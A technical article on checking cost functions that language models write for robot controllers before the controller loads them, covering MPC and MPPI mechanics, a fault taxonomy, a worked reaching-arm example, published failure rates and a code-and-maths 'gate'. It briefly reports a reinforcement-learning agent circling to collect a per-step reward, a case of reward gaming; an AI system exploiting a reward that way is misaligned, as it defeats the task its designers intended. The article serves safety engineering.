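# Checking a robot cost function written by a language model before the controller uses it

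## How a cost written by a language model comes to move a robot

A cost function is a formula that gives each possible motion of a robot a number, and some robots move by making that number as small as they can. Engineers used to write these formulas by hand. Since about 2023 research groups have let language models write or retune them from an instruction such as "be faster" or "open the drawer", so that someone with no training in control engineering can change how a machine behaves. The result is a generated cost: a cost function whose code, terms or weights come from a language model. (Many papers speak of a reward function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

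Engineers can check a new cost function before it is first used on the physical robot. They can analyse its code, use it to score recorded motions, run it in simulation, limit the motion it produces, or ask a person to approve it. The errors these checks must catch depend on how the controller turns the function's value into movement.

### From a number to a movement

The navigation controller in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses a small, traditional, hand-written cost. It adds up a goal term, a wall term and one other term. The goal term is the distance between the robot and the target, summed over every step of the planned motion. Each term has a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others. If the goal weight is high enough, the lowest-cost motion will pass very close to the wall.

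An optimizing controller searches for the motion with the lowest cost, carries out its first step, and searches again. The usual form is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller predicts a short stretch of future motion with a model of the robot and plans afresh at every cycle. The length of that stretch is the horizon. Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, give the problem that the controller solves at time $t$ in essentially this form:

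$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_N,\;u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad h(x_k,u_k)=0,\quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0,\quad x_0=x(t)$$

Here $x_k$ is the robot's predicted state at step $k$ (for instance, its position and orientation), $u_k$ is the command at that step, and $N$ is the horizon in steps. The function $c$ gives the cost of a single step. The robot's dynamics model, $f$, predicts the next state from the present state and command, and $x(t)$ is the state that the sensors report now. The functions $h$ and $g$ express the hard constraints, which the solver must satisfy regardless of the cost.

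A designer who wants the robot to keep away from people can put that requirement in either $c$ or $g$. In $c$ it becomes a soft penalty, which the optimizer can trade against other terms. Suppose entering the half metre around a person adds 5 to the cost, and the detour around that person adds 8 to the goal term. Cutting through gives a total cost that is lower by 3, so the robot cuts through. In $g$ the requirement becomes a hard constraint, which the optimizer cannot trade away. But a hard constraint applies only to the predicted motion. When Ismail and colleagues moved their cube-stacking task from simulation to a real arm, collision failures rose from one run in 50 to three in ten, which they attribute to errors of up to about a centimetre in the measured positions.

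Some controllers solve this problem with gradients. Others sample, and the best-known sampling method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which tries many motions and averages them in a way that favours low cost. The controller starts from its current plan $U$, a sequence of commands over the horizon. It makes $K$ variants by adding random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the plan, predicts the motion that each variant would cause, and computes the total cost $S_i$ of each. Then it updates the plan:

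$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{-(S_i-\rho)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-(S_j-\rho)/\lambda}},\qquad U\leftarrow U+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The share $\alpha_i$ is how much variant $i$ counts in the average. MPPI papers also call it a weight, but it is unrelated to the weights on cost terms. The symbol $\rho$ is the lowest of the $K$ costs; *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it only for numerical conditioning, since it cancels out of the fraction. The temperature $\lambda$, a positive number, sets how strongly the average favours the lowest-cost variants. The robot executes the first command, and the controller shifts the rest of the plan forward by one step to start the next cycle, as *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots* (2026) describes.

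If three variants have costs of 10, 12 and 20 and the temperature $\lambda$ is 2, their shares of the average are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Multiplying every weight in the cost by ten preserves the ranking of the variants and the ratios between the terms, but it gives the lowest-cost variant more than 99.99% of the average, so the robot in effect follows one noisy sample. A language model that picks weights on an unusual scale can therefore change the motion without changing which variants the cost prefers. Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026) ran into this problem in *CoRAL* and made their controller readjust $\lambda$ at every cycle, so that the average always draws on the equivalent of about a fifth of the samples.

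The rule does not include $g$ or $h$, so in plain MPPI the designer has to write everything the robot must not do as a soft penalty, apart from simple caps on the commands. The averaged plan is also not one of the motions that the controller scored. If half the good samples pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, their average may run into it.

### What the model writes

The amount of freedom that designers give the language model has grown over the years. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave it the least. Their reward, with the sign turned round to make it a cost, is

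$$C(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $w_i$ a weight that cannot be negative. Each residual $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from some target, the parameters $\psi_i$ hold the target, and $n_i$ is a norm, a smooth function that is smallest when the residual is zero. For body height $h$ (here a height, not a constraint) the residual is simply $h-\psi$, with $\psi$ the height that the instruction calls for. The researchers wrote all the residuals in advance. One GPT-4 prompt turned the user's instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template, and another turned the description into calls to ready-made functions that set the numbers. For a raised paw the code amounts to little more than the name of a foot and a height in metres.

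MuJoCo MPC, an optimizing controller built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, then found the motion. On 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand, the method reliably handled 90%, compared with 50% for a method in which the language model strung together predefined skills. A mistake in this design is nearly always a wrong number or a missing term in a formula that an engineer has already examined. Relying on such formulas makes the method less flexible, and Yu and colleagues left the reliable design of rewards from scratch to future work.

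In NARRATE, GPT-4 splits an instruction into subtasks and, for each, writes an objective and lists of equality and inequality constraints in the notation of CasADi, a software package for numerical optimization. In the task "cook the steak", two arms must carry a pan by its handles. The model wrote an objective that draws both grippers towards the stove and an equality constraint that keeps the distance between them fixed so that the pan does not fall. In simulated cube stacking, the system succeeded in 92% of runs with the generated constraints and 50% without them, and most of the extra failures were collisions. Ismail and colleagues added a few fixed constraints that keep the gripper above the table and limit its speed, but they acknowledge that "there is no verification for the constraints predicted by the LLM". A solver enforces a wrong constraint as strictly as a right one, so making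 a constraint hard gives no protection if the model wrote it incorrectly.

In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (2024), Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini write the code of the cost freely but do not let it change the constraints against collision. When a user speaks to the wheeled robot, the model is first prompted to decide whether the present cost can serve the request. It can for "Be faster", which needs only new numbers, but "Follow the closest human" needs a new term, which the model writes from a second prompt that lists standard terms as examples. Because language models are unreliable with numbers, a further prompt has the model rate the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and the software divides each rating by the mean of all ratings to get the weight. When someone asked for smoother driving, the model sometimes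 raised the ratings for smoothness but raised those for path-following more, so after the division the final weights on smoothness did not go up.

In CoRAL, the language model writes a whole Python function, and the MPPI controller minimizes the value it returns. The robot is an arm that pushes, flips and picks up objects. Cicek and colleagues print the function GPT-4o wrote for one task, in which the arm pushes a cutting board over the edge of a table and then lifts it by the handle. The function scores how far the handle sticks out and how still the board lies. It uses that score to shift gradually from one set of terms (follow the push point, keep contact, do not let the board drift) to another (line up the gripper, lift). The weights range from 0.001 to 32. CoRAL uses a soft penalty for where the arm should touch the object, because the model's coordinates are imprecise and the optimizer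 may find a better spot nearby.

If the arm keeps failing, the language model receives the source code of the failing cost and a short history of the attempt, then writes a new version. In simulation, CoRAL flipped a box against a wall in seven of ten attempts, while the Language to Rewards method succeeded in one. The comparison comes from CoRAL's designers, and CoRAL also had advantages that have little to do with the form of the cost, such as a memory of earlier successes.

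Language to Rewards, NARRATE and Hey Robot are best read as the origins of this approach. They and CoRAL all ran on models that their makers have since replaced, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a current model would write. The architecture is still in use, for example in the 2026 driving paper quoted above for its MPPI rule. There is now a rival approach without a cost function. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can command a robot arm directly from camera images, and that it averaged 22.48% success over 42 simulated tasks, ahead of the specially trained policies in the same comparison. This weakens the original argument for generated costs, which was that language models know too little about low-level robot commands to issue them. The argument from speed remains, and Qin and colleagues list slow inference and high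 resource use as obstacles.

### Two speeds, and the gap between them

A language model takes seconds to answer, and a moving robot cannot wait that long for its next command. The systems above therefore run the language model and the controller at separate rates. CoRAL runs a low-level joint controller at 1,000 cycles a second, MPPI at ten, and the language model at roughly one. One cycle a second looks optimistic for a function of about seventy lines, given that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues measured about four seconds for a much shorter cost. In Hey Robot, a change of weights took about three seconds to affect the robot's behaviour, and a new cost took about seven. The controller keeps using the old cost in the meantime. At the 2.5 metres per second that the robot averaged in a simulated corridor, it would travel about 17 metres in seven seconds.

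Once the generated cost function is active, the controller calls it in every control cycle. CoRAL samples 256 motions of 32 steps per cycle, so the Python function runs 8,192 times every tenth of a second, on predicted states that nobody has seen. A person or a test program has time to examine the function carefully only before the controller starts using it.

A check belongs after the model has finished writing the cost and before the controller loads it. Hey Robot rebuilds the solver from the new code and then reloads it, so a check can examine the code before the rebuild, which itself takes time, or the finished solver before the reload. In NARRATE, the check can go between the model's list of expressions and the set-up of the MPC problem. The right point is harder to find in Language to Rewards because the generated code ends by calling a function that sends the new values to the robot,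 so a check has to intercept that call. CoRAL also stores costs from successful attempts and can load one into the controller for a similar task without querying the model again, so a check attached only to the model's output would miss the reused cost.

Language models also write rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control policy by trial and error. Eureka (2023) is the standard example, and Cicek and colleagues note that it works offline. The reward is first used to train a policy, which engineers can watch in simulation before they deploy it. An optimizing controller has no such intermediate step unless someone adds one, so a new cost function can move the motors within one cycle of its activation.

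The controller chooses whatever motion makes the cost small. Even with reward terms written by hand, Yu and colleagues saw the optimizer discover fast, dexterous manoeuvres that the real hardware could not perform. Nothing in the reward discouraged them, so the team had to add a term that penalizes quick arm movements. The controller also optimizes a cost that is wrong. When asked for a cost that maximizes the distance to the nearest person, the language model in Hey Robot once wrote one that minimizes it. The code was valid, but a robot using it would drive up to the person, and the collision constraint would stop it only where the circle representing the robot touches the circle representing the person.

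Errors of this sort are easy to miss when reading. NARRATE's example cost for moving the gripper on top of a blue cube, as printed, has its minimum one cube's width *below* the cube. This is probably a typesetting error, since the real system stacked cubes well, but nobody corrected it before publication, even though the paper is about such formulas. In CoRAL's cutting-board function, the penalty for losing contact reads a contact flag from the simulator. If the flag is missing, the function assumes contact, so the penalty is zero for every motion and no error message appears.

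The controller cannot detect a fault in the cost by itself, because the cost is its only measure of how well the robot is doing. NARRATE moves on to the next subtask when the value of the generated cost falls below a threshold, when that value stops changing, or when time runs out. If the cost is faulty, the robot can reach the wrong place, record a low value there, and continue with the plan.

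## The faults a check has to find

A check can only find faults that its designer has thought of. The seven kinds of fault below cover most of the failures that researchers have described in generated cost functions and related robot programs. A single bad line can belong to two kinds.

| Fault | Example on a robot |
|---|---|
| Code that does not run | The cost calls a function named `distance_to_cup`, which does not exist. |
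| Numerical fault | The cost divides by the gap between gripper and cup, which is zero on contact. |
| Wrong sign, unit, coordinate frame or object | An arm that should reach 30 cm forward gets the number 30 in a formula that works in metres. |
| Badly balanced weights | Arriving early counts for so much that a cart scrapes along a shelf. |
| Cost that an unwanted motion satisfies | The cost asks for a small gap between cup and tray, so the arm knocks the tray towards the cup. |
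| Misread instruction | "Leave the cup by the sink" becomes a target inside the sink. |
| Sound cost in the wrong situation | A cost tuned for an empty corridor stays active when visitors walk in. |

Code that does not run is the least dangerous fault, because the software can detect the error and keep the old cost. How often it happens depends heavily on the model. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), a small language model produced Python errors in 77 of 80 robot programming tasks before further training, though it was writing programs that command a robot directly, not costs. GPT-4 wrote costs and constraints for NARRATE and caused no code errors in 300 simulated runs. Valid code can also call the wrong function. In *M³P-R1* (2026), a language model writes whole motion-planning problems for a solver, so its results are also only indirect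 evidence about costs. Of its failed outputs, 42% did not run and another 18% used an unsuitable function, such as a constraint on rotation in a drone-navigation task.

Numerical faults come in three forms: an undefined value, a cost with no minimum, and a term that the solver cannot differentiate. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues wrote their prompt with the last two in mind. To keep a robot far from a person, they tell the model to use the inverse of the squared distance, which can never fall below zero. The more obvious cost, minus the squared distance, would fall without limit as the robot drives away. The inverse is undefined at a distance of zero, so the generated term adds a small constant to the denominator. In MPPI, a single undefined value can ruin a whole cycle, because every sample's weight in the average is divided by a sum that includes that value. MPPI does not need derivatives,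 but gradient-based solvers do. Ismail and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee that the language model will write differentiable functions, and the task fails when it does not.

A wrong sign or unit produces a number without complaint. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues print this generated term for keeping a safe distance $d$ between the robot at $p$ and the nearest person at $o$:

$$\big(\lVert o-p\rVert^2-d\big)^2\quad\text{applied only if}\quad \lVert o-p\rVert^2-d>0$$

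The formula compares a squared distance with an unsquared one, so a safe distance of 1.5 m puts the boundary at $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$ m. It also applies the penalty only when the robot is outside the boundary, which penalizes the robot for keeping away. In simulation, however, a robot told to stay 1.5 m from pedestrians came no closer than 1.16 m on average, compared with the usual 0.22 m, so the printed formula may not be the code that ran.

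The cost can also measure the wrong thing. In the cutting-board task, Cicek and colleagues sometimes got a cost that switched from pushing to grasping once the board's edge had passed the table's edge by a small threshold. To grasp the board, the arm needs the handle to stick out and the board to have stopped sliding. With the weaker condition, the arm can reach for the handle before there is room to grip it. Such faulty conditions appeared in fewer than 10% of trials but did more harm than small errors in the weights. Other generated robot programs also often confuse objects. *RegHarness* (2026) attributes 16 of 40 failed trials to the wrong object or part, though a language-model agent assigned the causes.

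A cost function whose terms are all correct can still produce bad motion if the weights are badly balanced. Cicek and colleagues saw the distance to the goal weighted 1,000 times as heavily as the loss of contact, so the controller effectively ignored contact. They then told the model to justify each weight and keep it roughly between 0.1 and 10, but the cutting-board function they print has weights well outside that range, so the instruction doesn't guarantee balanced weights. Omitting a term is the extreme case, equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. When Yu and colleagues removed the step that first describes the motion in words, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but omitted the term that draws the hand towards the handle.

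A weight can be adequate for most of a route but too low at one bend. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes a robot whose MPPI cost was not generated by a language model. The robot followed its reference line closely at speed, but within 400 milliseconds the lowest-cost motion had begun to cut inside the line towards dense vegetation, and a person had to intervene. According to the paper, the weight on staying near the line was most likely too low, and too few of the sampled motions ran close to it.

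Sometimes the cost rewards the wrong behaviour, and the optimizer produces it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a case from reinforcement learning in a small grid world, where the agent had to get through a locked door. The generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and solved the task in about 5% of attempts. CoRAL's cutting-board cost has a milder version of this fault. The instruction was only to pick the board up, but the cost subtracts up to 32 times the height of the lifted board, with no cap on the height. That term is therefore lowest when the arm holds the board as high as it can reach.

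When the language model misreads an instruction, it writes a cost function that is correct for a different task. The user is partly responsible if the wording is vague. *RoboInspector* (2025) tested 168 combinations of task, instruction and language model on VoxPoser, whose generated code builds a three-dimensional cost map for a planner. This code is closer to a generated cost function than most robot programs are. On simple tasks, the success rate rose from about 70% with the least detailed instructions to about 82% with the most detailed.

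The last fault is a mismatch between the values used in the formula and the actual scene. CoRAL's cutting-board function needs the position of the table's edge. If that number is missing, the function assumes that the edge is 25 cm ahead of where the board started, and it counts the handle as fully exposed 6 cm past that point. On a table whose edge is 40 cm away, it would count the handle as fully exposed when the handle was still 9 cm short of the edge. Values can also be out of date. The system in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* retunes its cost whenever the vehicle enters a new scenario, but the car keeps using the old scenario's weights until the new ones arrive.

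### A reaching arm in five versions

An arm moves along a line towards a goal at 1.0 m. The area around a person starts at 0.8 m, and the operator tolerates up to 2 cm of intrusion. At position $x$, in metres, the generated cost is

$$J(x)=g\,(x-1)^2+p\,\max(0,\;x-0.8)^2,\qquad g=10$$

The weight $g$ pulls the arm toward the goal, and $p$ is the soft penalty for entering the person's area. If we ignore the horizon, the arm's dynamics and sampling noise, the arm comes to rest where $J$ is lowest.

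Below 0.8 m the penalty is zero and $J$ falls steadily as the arm advances, so the arm always gets at least as far as the edge of the area. Beyond the edge the slope of the cost is

$$J'(x)=2g(x-1)+2p(x-0.8)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the resting position, and subtracting 0.8 gives the depth of the intrusion:

$$x^*=\frac{g+0.8\,p}{g+p},\qquad x^*-0.8=\frac{0.2\,g}{g+p}$$

This point is a minimum only if the curve bends upwards there, which requires $J''=2(g+p)>0$, or $p>-g$.

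| Version | $p$ | Person's area really starts at | Arm stops at | Intrusion | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 0.80 m | 0.81 m | 1 cm | none |
| B | 10 | 0.80 m | 0.90 m | 10 cm | badly balanced weights |
| C | −5 | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 40 cm | wrong sign |
| D | −10 | 0.80 m | nowhere | no limit | wrong sign, no minimum |
| E | 190 | 0.70 m | 0.81 m | 11 cm | sound cost, wrong situation |

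For positive $p$, the intrusion shrinks as $p$ grows but never reaches zero, because the optimizer always accepts some intrusion in exchange for progress toward the goal. Keeping it within 2 cm requires $0.2g/(g+p)\le 0.02$, so $p$ must be at least nine times $g$, or 90. Version A's $p$ is more than large enough. In Version B, the arm stops halfway between the edge of the area and the goal because both terms have the same weight, a choice that can look reasonable to someone reading the function.

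In version C the penalty has become a bonus, the kind of error that results when a model writes a reward for a controller that expects a cost. The arm passes the goal and stops 20 cm beyond it, where the growing pull back towards the goal balances the bonus. In version D the squared terms cancel, and beyond 0.8 m the cost is simply

$$J(x)=3.6-4x$$

It falls by 4 for every further metre, so the arm keeps going until a joint limit or some other constraint stops it.

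Version E has the same code and weights as A. The person is at 0.70 m, but the cost still has 0.80 m written into it. If the formula used the true boundary $b$, the intrusion would be $(1-b)\,g/(g+p)$, or 1.5 cm, which the operator would accept.

Version A is also easy to make less safe by accident. Only the ratio of $p$ to $g$ affects where the arm stops, so a language model that raises $g$ in response to "be faster" also weakens the protection of the person, even though neither the request nor the edit mentions the person. With $p$ left at 190, the intrusion exceeds 2 cm once $g$ passes about 21, and it reaches 2.7 cm at $g=30$.

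### How often generated costs fail

Few researchers have directly measured the faults in cost functions written by language models. Most report whether the robot completed its task, so their results combine faults in the cost function with faults in perception, physics and planning. The totals below are sums over each paper's tasks.

| Source | Model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023, simulation | GPT-4 | 17 tasks, 10 generated rewards each, 50 runs per reward | 90% of tasks |
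| Ismail and colleagues, 2024, simulation | GPT-4 | 6 tasks, 50 runs each | 193 of 300 runs (64%) |
| Ismail and colleagues, real arm | GPT-4 | 4 tasks, 10 runs each | 32 of 40 runs (80%) |
| Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 requests, 10 tries each | 58 of 60 cost functions (97%) |
| Cicek and colleagues, 2026, simulation | GPT-4o | 6 tasks, 10 runs each | 50 of 60 runs (83%) |
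| Cicek and colleagues, without refinement | GPT-4o | same tasks | 25 of 60 runs (42%) |
| Cicek and colleagues, real arm | GPT-4o | same tasks | 46 of 60 runs (77%) |

The 90% from 2023 is a share of tasks, not of reward functions. Yu and colleagues define their pass rate as the percentage of tasks solved when the system generates several pieces of code and keeps the best. A robot that loads the first cost it receives doesn't benefit from this selection. *HuGo* (2026) shows how much selection can matter, though for generated humanoid control programs rather than costs. The mean success rate was 43.9% for a single program and 79.1% for the best of ten. When Cicek and colleagues ran the Language to Rewards method on their own six tasks, which involve more pushing and flipping, it succeeded in 29 of 60 runs.

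Only Martinez-Baselga and colleagues scored the cost functions themselves. They found two failures: the reversed sign already described, and a safe distance written as a fixed constant, which a user could not adjust later. Only the reversed sign would have sent the robot the wrong way. The requests were short and plain, such as "Reach the goal", and for some of them the model only had to name terms that the prompt supplied. The 97% score is therefore probably close to the best that model could do.

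In NARRATE's simulated runs, 74 of the 107 failures were planning failures, in which the robot finished without doing what the instruction asked, and 33 were collisions. Ismail and colleagues trace most failures to the step that splits the instruction into subtasks, before the model writes any cost. Success rates rose when an expert took over that step. A check on the cost alone would often have received a well-formed formula for the wrong subtask. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) reports 50 runs per task of a method that learns its costs from demonstrations. The method's failures came from imprecise formulas, which left blocks slightly off centre so that the stack collapsed.

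CoRAL's 83% success rate includes the benefit of rewriting the cost after the robot fails and trying again. Without this loop the rate was 42%, which is the more relevant figure for a check before first use. That figure understates how often the cost was sound, because the loop also corrects the robot's estimates of mass and friction, and some of the runs lost without it had a sound cost but a bad friction estimate. For comparison, expert-written costs succeeded in 41 of 60 runs with one cost per task, and in 57 of 60 with a separate cost for each stage.

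These samples are small, so nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A newer model than those in the table would probably write fewer broken programs and reverse fewer signs, but it would be no better at locating the edge of the tabletop or a person if nobody supplied those positions.

Results on the cutting-board task show roughly how many failures come from such inputs. CoRAL succeeded in five of ten runs with estimated positions and refined estimates of mass and friction, in seven with the true positions, and in eight with the true positions, mass and friction. The two failures that remained with perfect measurements must come from the cost, the contact strategy or the controller.

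## Checking the code, the weights and the mathematics

Before a new cost function reaches a simulator, a program, here called the gate, can check its code and arithmetic. A function that fails any check does not load. The gate parses the code, allows only listed names and operations, checks the units, signs and weights, evaluates the function at chosen states, and compiles it. Interval analysis, solver proofs and property-based tests come last because they take the most work to set up.

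### Reading the code before running it

A parser turns the code into a syntax tree, in which each operation is a node with its inputs as branches below it. Code with a missing bracket can't be parsed, so the gate rejects it at once. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), which concerns vehicles driving in convoy, a language model analysed the surrounding code before writing a reward. This step removed many undefined variables and logical errors, and the few remaining syntax errors were mostly missing closing brackets.

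Next, the gate compares every name in the tree with a list. For a cost, the list holds the inputs that the robot's software supplies, such as the gripper position or the distance to the nearest person, and a small set of operations: arithmetic, powers, square roots, minimum, maximum, and a conditional that the solver accepts. The gate refuses code that contains any other name. This stops calls to functions that do not exist, like `distance_to_cup`, and code that opens files or loads other software. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a simple version that limits generated rewards to the mathematics library and a few built-in functions such as `abs` and `min`. In Python, code can bypass this limit by reaching forbidden functions through special attributes of ordinary objects, so the gate should refuse those attributes too.

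Giving the list to the language model also helps. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a study of robot hands that manipulate objects by touch, code failures fell sharply when the prompt included the name and type of every available variable.

A cost function should return the same value for the same motion every time, so the gate should also reject code that stores values between calls. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in some of the steel-rolling controllers that a language model wrote. It would be especially harmful in MPPI, because a sample's cost could depend on how many samples the controller had scored before it.

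The gate should have a separate rule against default values. CoRAL's cutting-board cost uses them for the contact flag and the table's edge, and each appears in the syntax tree as a read with a fallback value. If the gate rejects such reads and confirms that every input exists, a missing input produces an error message while the old cost is still running, instead of a silent fault after the new one takes over.

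The gate can also reject a cost function that lacks certain terms. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tell their model always to include penalties on acceleration and turning rate and a term for tracking the reference speed. A few lines of code can confirm that these terms are present. But a fixed list covers only the terms that every task needs, so it would not have caught the omission in Yu and colleagues' experiments of a term to draw the hand towards the drawer handle.

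### Units, frames and signs

If the gate is given the unit of every input, it can work up the tree and compute the unit of each intermediate result. It would then reject the printed safe-distance term from Hey Robot without running it, because the term subtracts metres from square metres. Unit checkers already exist for robot code in general. *SA4U* (2022) presents a static analysis for unit errors and cites an earlier tool, Phriky-Units, that works without code annotations from programmers.

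Unit-checking tools have difficulty with cost functions because the weights hide units. An engineer can add a distance term in square metres to an effort term in square newtons only because each weight implicitly carries a unit that makes the terms compatible. Unless someone declares those units, the checker can find errors inside a term but has to accept any sum of terms. It also misses wrong values. If the language model writes a target of 30 instead of 0.3, the units are still consistent, and only a range limit on the target, such as the reach of the arm, will catch the error.

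Coordinate frames need labels separate from units. A cup's position measured from the camera and a gripper's position measured from the robot's base are both in metres, so a unit checker will allow one to be subtracted from the other. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) describes a type checker that treats the frame as part of a variable's type.

The gate can check signs using simple facts about operations: a square is never negative, nor is $\max(0,\cdot)$, and multiplying by a negative weight reverses the sign. If the designer has labelled a term as a penalty, the gate can determine whether it could go below zero, and so catch a penalty that has turned into a bonus. It would miss Hey Robot's reversed distance term, because a squared distance with a positive weight is an ordinary cost term.

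That fault calls for a test of direction. The gate evaluates the cost with the person 1 m away and again with the person 3 m away, keeping everything else equal, and requires the second cost to be lower. Someone has to specify which cost should be lower. If the same language model does this, a misreading of the instruction can make both the cost function and the test wrong.

### Checking the weights as the controller will use them

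Many systems let the language model choose ratings, which software converts into weights. The gate should check the converted weights, because a conversion can move a weight whose rating nobody touched. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* shows how far. The model rates six terms with integers $\lambda_i$ from 1 to 10, and the software computes each weight as

$$\omega_i=\hat\omega_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda},\qquad \bar\lambda=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\lambda_j$$

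where $\hat\omega_i$ is a nominal value that an expert tuned by hand. The nominal value is 100 for the adjustable collision term and 2.2 for the speed term. Dividing by the mean keeps the total size of the cost roughly steady, which matters in MPPI because the temperature depends on it.

The collision weight is lowest when the model rates collision 1 and everything else 10. The mean is then $51/6=8.5$, and the weight is $100/8.5\approx 12$. The weight is highest when the model rates collision 10 and everything else 1, which gives a mean of 2.5 and a weight of 400. The table shows the calculation for these extremes and for some of the ratings that GPT-4o-mini produced.

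| Ratings: speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, lane position, collision | Collision weight | Speed weight | Collision weight ÷ speed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 | 12 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 400 | 0.9 | 455 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 | 55 | 2.4 | 23 |
| "Prioritize safety over progress": 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 150 | 1.2 | 121 |
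| Clear road, accelerate: 7, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 3.1 | 32 |
| "We are very late": 9, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 115 | 4.6 | 25 |

In the fourth row the collision rating is still 5, but its weight has nearly halved because the other ratings went up. A gate that checked only the collision rating would not detect this drop.

The exact limits of the rating scale also matter, because a zero would switch off the adjustable collision term and six zeros would make the software divide by zero. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, but its printed prompt allows 0 to 10. The model sets the reference speed directly, outside the rating scale, so the speed needs its own limit.

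Range limits would still have accepted the weights that caused a crash. The researchers gave the model a description of a car that had already joined a clear lane, and it returned the sixth row of the table. They then used those weights from the start of a ramp merge, before the car had joined anything, and in simulation it hit another vehicle. Every rating was in the middle of the scale, and the collision weight was exactly nominal. A limit on the ratio of collision weight to speed weight doesn't solve the problem either. The weights for "We are very late" have a lower ratio, and with them the car completed its merge in a different scenario. The faulty part was the match between weights and situation, which does not appear in the numbers. (A passenger also has to approve each change, but sees only a description in everyday language.)

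The cost contains another collision term, which applies when the estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold and has a very high weight that the model cannot change. Fixing this weight is sound practice and simplifies the gate's checks, but it gives no guarantee in MPPI. If every sampled motion incurs the same fixed penalty, the penalty cancels out of the average and has no effect on the plan.

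Designers can avoid the scale problem by asking the language model for a function that defines the safe states instead of a cost. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes such a function, $\phi$, for a lane-keeping system, and a state is safe when $\phi\ge 0$. Multiplying $\phi$ by ten leaves the safe set unchanged, and Wang and colleagues report consistent performance with differently written versions of $\phi$. A gate would still have to check that the sign is right, because replacing $\phi$ with $-\phi$ swaps the safe and unsafe states.

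### Evaluating the function at chosen states

The gate now runs the cost for the first time, on perhaps a few dozen states an engineer has picked: the start, the goal, the joint limits, the edge of a forbidden area, and the moment of contact, when a distance is exactly zero. Each result must be a single finite number.

A solver that uses gradients needs more. MathWorks' *Specify Cost Function for Nonlinear MPC*, the manual page for a widely used control toolbox, requires a custom cost to be continuous and finite and to have finite first derivatives. An innocent-looking term can break the last condition. The plain distance from gripper to cup,

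$$d=\sqrt{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2},\qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial \Delta x}=\frac{\Delta x}{d}$$

has a derivative of $0/0$ when the gripper arrives. The cost itself is zero there, so a test of values alone passes. The squared distance has no such problem.

The gate can estimate each derivative numerically, from the cost just to either side of a state, and compare it with the one the solver will use. This check is important if the language model also wrote the derivative. MathWorks recommends supplying a derivative for speed, but a wrong one can lead the solver to a bad result even when the cost function is right. The toolbox's `validateFcns` command checks custom functions before simulation.

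The toolbox also lets the solver violate some constraints for a penalty. It measures the violation with a slack variable and requires that the cost not decrease as the slack grows. A sign error here, where few people would look for one, would let the solver lower the cost by violating the constraint.

Sample states miss faults that lie outside the usual range. The manual's own example is

$$J=10u_1^2+5x_2^3+x_1$$

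where $u_1$ is a command and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are states. At ordinary values it returns ordinary numbers, but the cube falls without limit as $x_2$ becomes more negative, so unless something bounds the states the cost has no minimum. The gate should therefore also try values far beyond normal operation and refuse a cost that keeps falling. The sentence under the formula describes a different goal altogether, involving a reference value and a product of a command and a state. No test of the formula could reveal that mismatch.

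If the controller turns the cost into machine code, the next step is to compile it, because some faults appear only then. For example, the MathWorks toolbox can generate C or C++ only from functions saved in separate files, so a cost that runs in the interpreter may still fail to build. The gate should then run the compiled version on the same sample states and compare the results with the earlier ones, because the controller will use the compiled version.

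### Checking whole ranges of states

A few dozen states are a tiny fraction of those the controller will visit. Interval analysis covers a whole range of states at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For the reaching arm, the cost is $J(x)=10(x-1)^2+p\max(0,x-0.8)^2$. If $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1.5 m, then $x-1$ lies between $-1$ and 0.5, its square between 0 and 1, and the goal term between 0 and 10. The penalty in version A, where $p=190$, lies between 0 and 93.1. The total therefore lies between 0 and 103.1, so the cost can't be negative or infinite in this range.

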